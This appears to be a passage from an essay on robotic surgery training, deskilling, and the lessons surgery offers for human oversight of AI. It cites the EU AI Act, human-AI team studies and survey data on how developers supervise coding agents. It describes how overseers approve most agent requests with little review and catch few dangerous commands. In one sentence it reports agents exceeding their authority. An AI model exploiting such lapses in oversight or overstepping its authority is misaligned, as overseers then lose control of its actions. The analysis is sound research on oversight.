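Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, found that residents participated much more at a community programme in Cincinnati. In 66 operations, residents were at the controls for a median of 51–75% of the time. Senior residents did 58 of these operations, while juniors typically had no more than a quarter of the console time. The most common operation was groin hernia repair, which is far less dangerous than work on the pulmonary artery. Residents also chose which cases to report, and they may have favoured those in which they had done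 a lot.

Time at the controls overstates how much of an operation a slow trainee does. Senior trainees at Ohio State had 23% of the time but made 15% of the movement, so they probably did less of the operation than their time suggests. Distance moved is also an imperfect measure, because it understates the work of skilled surgeons, who waste less movement.

Robots are only part of the reason trainees operate less. Guo and colleagues cite records from American veterans' hospitals, where residents were the main surgeon in 3.7% of chest operations in 2004 and 0.5% in 2019. Robots became more common in chest surgery over those years, but residents' independence also fell steeply in most other specialties.

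Giving trainees their own console helps them do more of the operation. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which trainee gynaecologists had 3.37 times the odds of performing a given surgical step when there were two consoles. If they did 30% of the steps with one console, they would do about 59% with two. Yet every operation in the Ohio State study used two consoles, so a second console doesn't guarantee that the attending will hand over control.

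Attendings have practical reasons to keep control of the robot. *The impact of resident training on robotic operative times* found that robotic operations took significantly longer with residents early in the academic year, when many residents are new to their roles. Residents saved an estimated 4.6 minutes outside the operation by helping to prepare and move the patient, but this offset only part of the delay.

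Joint replacement is a closer clinical parallel to automation, because robots such as the MAKO already restrict where the surgeon can cut. *Impact of robotic total hip and knee arthroplasty*, a review of the effect on training, describes a national survey of orthopaedic trainees. Of those with robotic training, 44.4% said attendings had given them increasing autonomy. Most were uncomfortable using the robot independently, although 71.4% thought it had educational value. According to the review, autonomy is coming to mean planning the case and controlling the software rather than carrying out the steps by hand. Such a survey can't show whether these trainees could replace a knee with ordinary instruments. To find out, researchers would have to train some residents mainly with the robot and others mainly without it, then have both groups operate manually.

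### Practising with a drill that stops itself

The psychologists and surgeons in Berlin and Leipzig ran an experiment of this type on navigated control, the system that stops a drill at the edge of a safe area. They taught 21 advanced medical students to drill away bone behind the ear of an artificial skull. All the students first operated by hand as a baseline. They then practised the operation five times, in sessions of about 90 minutes, and compared each result with a model one. For this practice, 11 were randomly assigned to use the automatic stop and 10 to work without it. At the end, everyone operated by hand again.

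The students improved on most measures. The table combines both groups.

| Measure | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to protected structures | 3 | 0 |
| Completed steps recalled, of 7 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Correct answers about anatomy, of 3 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Error in estimating the time remaining | 11.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Reported workload (0–20) | 9.8 | 6.7 |

They also worked faster and responded sooner to a tone, which was a test of their spare attention. The two groups' improvement did not differ significantly on any measure, although the researchers had expected the automatic stop to interfere with learning. The researchers suggest that the stop showed students where the limit was by blocking dangerous movements. The students could also see the bone directly and compare it with what the system did.

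The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. Suppose practising with the system really left students half a standard deviation behind, so that the average student in the manual group would outperform about 69% of those who had used the system. With groups of 10 and 11, researchers would detect a gap of that size only about one time in five. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations.

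The absence of injuries is weak evidence too. If students who had practised with the system injured something in one operation out of ten, a group of 11 would still have a 31% chance of finishing without an injury. The final test also used a skull with standard anatomy, without the exposed vein that some participants injured in the team's other experiment. Students who had relied on the stop would be most likely to slip near a structure like that.

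The experiment leaves open whether one way of practising produces better drilling. The manual group's drilling was rated significantly better over the two tests together, perhaps partly because those students were better to begin with. The groups' improvement did not differ significantly (p just under 0.1), but the estimated size of the difference (η² = 0.14) is large by the usual convention. The researchers argue that their finding is sound because every effect that involved comparing the groups was very small, but this is not true of drilling quality.

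Even a larger experiment with the same result would be weak evidence about how trainees learn when a robot works alone. The students with the automatic stop got as much manual practice as the others because they held the drill and removed all the bone themselves, whereas a resident who watches a robot sew five rows of stitches gets no manual practice.

### Can AI teach surgery faster?

Oettl and colleagues are optimistic about AI in training despite their warning. They compare it to the calculator, which in their view freed mathematicians for harder problems. They argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only with full automation, which they define as a machine doing a medical task without ongoing oversight. But a resident gets no practice in sewing while overseeing a robot that sews. A surgeon whose robot fails partway through closing a wound may also have to finish by hand, whereas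 a broken calculator can be replaced.

Their evidence also doesn't show what trainees can do alone. They describe radiology residents who scored lung disease on X-rays more accurately while using an AI tool, with 22% higher agreement between readers. To find out whether the residents had learned anything, researchers would have had to test them again without the tool.

*Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of AI in robotic training, averaging 22 participants each. It counts the da Vinci's standard simulator as an AI platform, so much of its evidence is about simulation. The results for AI feedback are mixed. In a 2024 trial by Runzhuo Ma's team, trainees did two rounds of suturing. The needle-handling scores of those who received AI feedback rose by 0.30, while the control group's fell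 by 0.02. Weaker trainees benefited most. In a 2022 trial by Jeremy Brown's team, automated ratings of peg transfer may have made trainees more aware of how well they were doing, but did not seem to speed up their early learning.

Improvement from one round to the next may not last. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* says the critical test is whether performance persists when the guidance is removed. It warns that a trainee who follows continuous prompts can complete an operation without forming a lasting picture of the anatomy or the order of steps. The learners who sewed along a path shown by AI did keep their advantage once the path was removed, but they had made every movement themselves, as had the students with the self-stopping drill.

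Skills can also fade without practice. Zhang and colleagues include a 2012 trial in which doctors trained on a robotic simulator, took a break and then trained again. All of them eventually regained their competence, and those who had learned fastest also relearned fastest. This is encouraging for surgeons who have time for a refresher course, but less so for those who must take over from a robot without time to retrain.

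Simulation can prepare people for real operations. In randomised trials cited by the cardiac review, virtual-reality training improved performance in the operating room, and in others simulator practice improved keyhole suturing. But senior surgeons told Beane that simulators did not include enough of the ways that problems arise and make each other worse. The public videos that residents studied had a similar gap. Surgeons tend to share recordings of operations that went well, and a trainee who learned only from these would have no practice in fixing bad stitches.

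### Comparing the safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to require a minimum number of operations by hand. American surgical residents must already complete at least 100 basic and 75 complex keyhole operations before they graduate. According to Guo and colleagues, they also need 20 chest operations, at least 5 of them through an open chest. Training bodies could set a similar minimum for rows of stitches sewn without a robot. But a count of operations doesn't show how much of each one the trainee did. Guo and colleagues suggest checking this with console records, but nobody knows yet what share should count, and the records don't cover open surgery.

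Hospitals could also schedule some operations without automation, but they would have to give up more automation for trainees than for qualified surgeons. Suppose a department closes 1,000 wounds a year, each with one row of stitches, and takes on five new residents a year, each of whom must sew an illustrative 100 rows before finishing. Residents would then have to sew 500 rows a year, so the robot could do no more than half. For a qualified surgeon, sewing about one row in 30 by hand might be enough.

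If the robot sews better than a resident, patients would be somewhat worse off when the resident does the sewing. At Ohio State, operations in which trainees did more were not significantly longer or more expensive, but patients lost slightly more blood. Guo and colleagues reported an increase of 2 to 3 mL for each percentage point of the operation that the trainee performed. That is hard to reconcile with an average loss of about 33 mL, because a trainee who did a quarter of the operation would add 50 to 75 mL. The researchers also could not adjust for how difficult each operation was.

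Takeover drills prepare people for events that are too rare to learn from in ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends simulating lost navigation, wrong prompts, failed devices, emergency conversion to open surgery, and disagreement between the software and what the surgeon finds. An instructor could stop a sewing robot after a shallow sixth stitch and have the trainee repair the row. Drills can't replace the minimum amount of manual practice, because a trainee who has never sewn an ordinary row will struggle to repair a torn one. The review also recommends simulation as a complement to real operating responsibility.

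Separate certification would show which surgeons can work without the machine. The Berlin and Leipzig team pointed out that if automated help did impair learning, hospitals should certify surgeons who had trained with it only for operations where it is available. Today's requirements mostly test whether a trainee is ready to use the robot, not whether they could finish an operation without it. *Impact of case-specific learning goal on robotic-assisted surgery care delivery* describes a programme in which residents must finish two online modules, score at least 90% on a simulator and assist at the bedside in five operations before they may sit at the console.

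To certify trainees for unassisted work, experienced surgeons would need to examine them as they operate by hand. According to the cardiac review, automated scoring is not ready for certification decisions, because researchers have mostly validated it on small datasets and standard simulator tasks. Certification also doesn't provide practice, so without a required minimum of manual work or operations scheduled for it, the test would mainly show how many trainees had practiced too little.

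All these measures take up time in the same years of training. Beane found that residents who had to learn both open and robotic surgery often mastered neither, because the curriculum had too little time for both. Trainees would also have to learn to supervise an autonomous robot. Hospitals could save training time by certifying some surgeons only for assisted work, but those surgeons could supervise a robot only in operations where a repair can wait until a colleague arrives.

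## What surgery can and cannot show about human oversight of AI

Testing surgeons before they supervise a robot would go further than most rules on human oversight of AI. Laws and company policies often allow an organisation to use a risky system as long as a person watches it, but they rarely require evidence that the person can catch its errors. Supporters of these rules see the person as protection against failures that nobody predicted, while critics think the rules rely on an untested safeguard. The evidence from surgery is relevant to this dispute, but some of it may not apply to people who supervise software, because surgeons work under unusual conditions.

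### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people can "effectively" oversee such a system while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
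- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A surgical robot that stops with a clip half closed on an artery has not halted in a safe state, even if it has a stop button. The article also does not specify what share of errors the overseer must catch, or mention the manual skill needed to finish the task.

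Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent automation bias, so awareness of it is weak protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. In surgery, the hospital controls much of the context, including how many rows of stitches a surgeon watches in an afternoon and who may interrupt the surgeon.

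These duties don't apply to surgical robots yet. The amendments of July 2026 moved the starting date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing says AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. A robot that sews by itself would almost certainly count as high-risk. The amendments exclude features that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health, so a manufacturer might argue that an autonomous camera is exempt.

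The duties could still change before they begin. The Commission may limit those that duplicate device law, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2028, the day the duties begin, to adopt clarifying rules. Taylor Wessing describes a pending proposal to regulate medical devices mainly through device law and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

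### Green's objection and the replies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies covering software such as the risk scores that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that an official be able to override the software, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

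Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. An official who approves every recommendation satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials who overrule the software often make matters worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explanations of the software's reasoning, meant to make oversight meaningful, can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

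Green then argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it can legitimise a flawed system by reassuring the public without fixing anything. The requirement also shifts blame to the operator, as in a moral crumple zone. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

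Green's argument applies only partly to surgery. A surgeon can often see that a stitch has torn, while a judge can't check at the time whether a defendant will reoffend. Green also objects to some systems, such as predictive policing, however accurate they are, but few people would object to the task of closing a wound. Still, a hospital would be making the mistake he describes if it accepted a robot with a high failure rate because a surgeon would be watching it.

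One reply is that poor rules are a reason to specify the overseer's role better. Green defines oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who supervise AI software start earlier, when they configure it and plan the work, and keep checking afterwards. A surgeon likewise oversees a robot by approving its plan and inspecting the result. A rule could specify what the surgeon must be able to see and do at each stage, and researchers could test whether surgeons meet those requirements.

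Green agrees about testing. He would require a government agency to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee an algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The agency would also need public approval before using the algorithm. He disagrees about how far better design and training can help. He expects some improvement, for instance from having people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice. But he doubts the problem will ever go away, because judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

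### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

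| Comparison | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better one alone. They did better together than either alone where people were better than the AI. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

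If this holds in surgery, a surgeon will improve the robot's results if they sew better than it does, but may replace good stitches with bad ones if they sew worse. However, in more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, as augmented dexterity does, which is too few to show whether that works better. Average performance can also hide rare disasters, so a surgeon who makes the typical row of stitches slightly worse could still be worth having if they stop the robot from clipping the main bile duct.

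AI software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files and running commands, offer a newer comparison. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

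The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers added little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

Anthropic was promoting the automated check, which it made the default for most subscribers in August 2026. The testers worked in a prepared environment where a mistake had no real consequences for them, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

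### How closely people supervise software agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so approving them isn't necessarily careless. The experiment provides better evidence of inattention, because testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hospital staff respond similarly to constant alarms. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest.

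People seem to review plans more closely than single actions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some of these rejections must reflect preference rather than danger, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they give some support to asking a surgeon to approve a whole row of stitches instead of each one.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, and only 20% logged or audited what the agent did. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions without close review.

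Higher stakes did not seem to make developers more careful. Those working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers and don't explain the difference. But they are some evidence against the assumption that responsibility for a dangerous outcome keeps a supervisor attentive, and the case for relying on surgeons rests partly on that assumption.

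Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. These practitioners did say that an action's consequences, their trust and time pressure affected how closely they checked it. The two findings could both be true if people look harder at a request that seems risky but those in risky jobs approve more requests overall. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. AI companies, including Anthropic, reported in 2026 that agents had also exceeded their authority, or tried to, outside simulations.

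Approval matters less when agents work for long periods without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but the longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users.

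Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. The data don't show how many problems users missed.

### Surgeons and developers compared

| Feature | Surgeon supervising a sewing robot | Developer supervising software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Has sewn many rows by hand | May be supervising unfamiliar work |
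| Systems watched | One | One or several |
| Visibility | Most movements are on screen, though tissue can hide the needle | Some actions leave no trace in the finished code |
| Time to intervene | Sometimes less than a second | Unlimited if the agent waits for approval, otherwise possibly none |
| Reversibility | A stitch can come out, but a cut duct stays cut | Most actions are reversible, but a leaked password stays leaked |

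Surgeons have more expertise in the work they supervise than developers using AI agents often do. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 54% of developers used agents to explore code or technology they didn't know. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding for 59%, and keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents was about as demanding (58%). Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners judged agents mainly by what they could observe, and were less sure how the agents made decisions and used data. How a surgical robot makes decisions can be just as unclear, but the surgeon sees most of what it does.

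Developers usually have a better chance than surgeons of undoing a mistake. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its agents' actions are irreversible, though it used its own AI to classify them. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones.

### Which findings should carry over

It is reasonable to treat surgery as the best case for human oversight only when the task is to notice errors. If expert surgeons miss visible errors while watching one machine, a developer with several agents and a partial view of each is unlikely to do better without help. But a surgeon's failure to stop a needle within a second is little evidence that a developer would fail with ten minutes to study a paused command.

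Findings that depend on how people divide their attention are the most likely to apply to other kinds of AI oversight. Experts as well as novices show automation bias, and driving studies also suggest that people can get worse at detecting problems when they watch for long periods. False alarms are also a problem with any agent that rarely fails. In software, as in surgery, a low workload is poor evidence of good supervision. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

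Loss of skill may carry over too, but it would cause different problems. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code. A developer can often take a day to recover that understanding, while a surgeon may have to sew immediately.

Other findings depend on one expert watching one machine. A surgeon can inspect all of a six-stitch plan, learn one robot's weaknesses and stay ready to stop it. These findings don't show that a person could supervise many agents at once. If each of ten agents needed its overseer's attention a tenth of the time, independently of the others, at least two would need it at the same moment 26% of the time, and the overseer would have to choose between them. The same problem would arise in surgery if one surgeon ran several operations at once, as many of the surgeons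 Beane spoke to expected.
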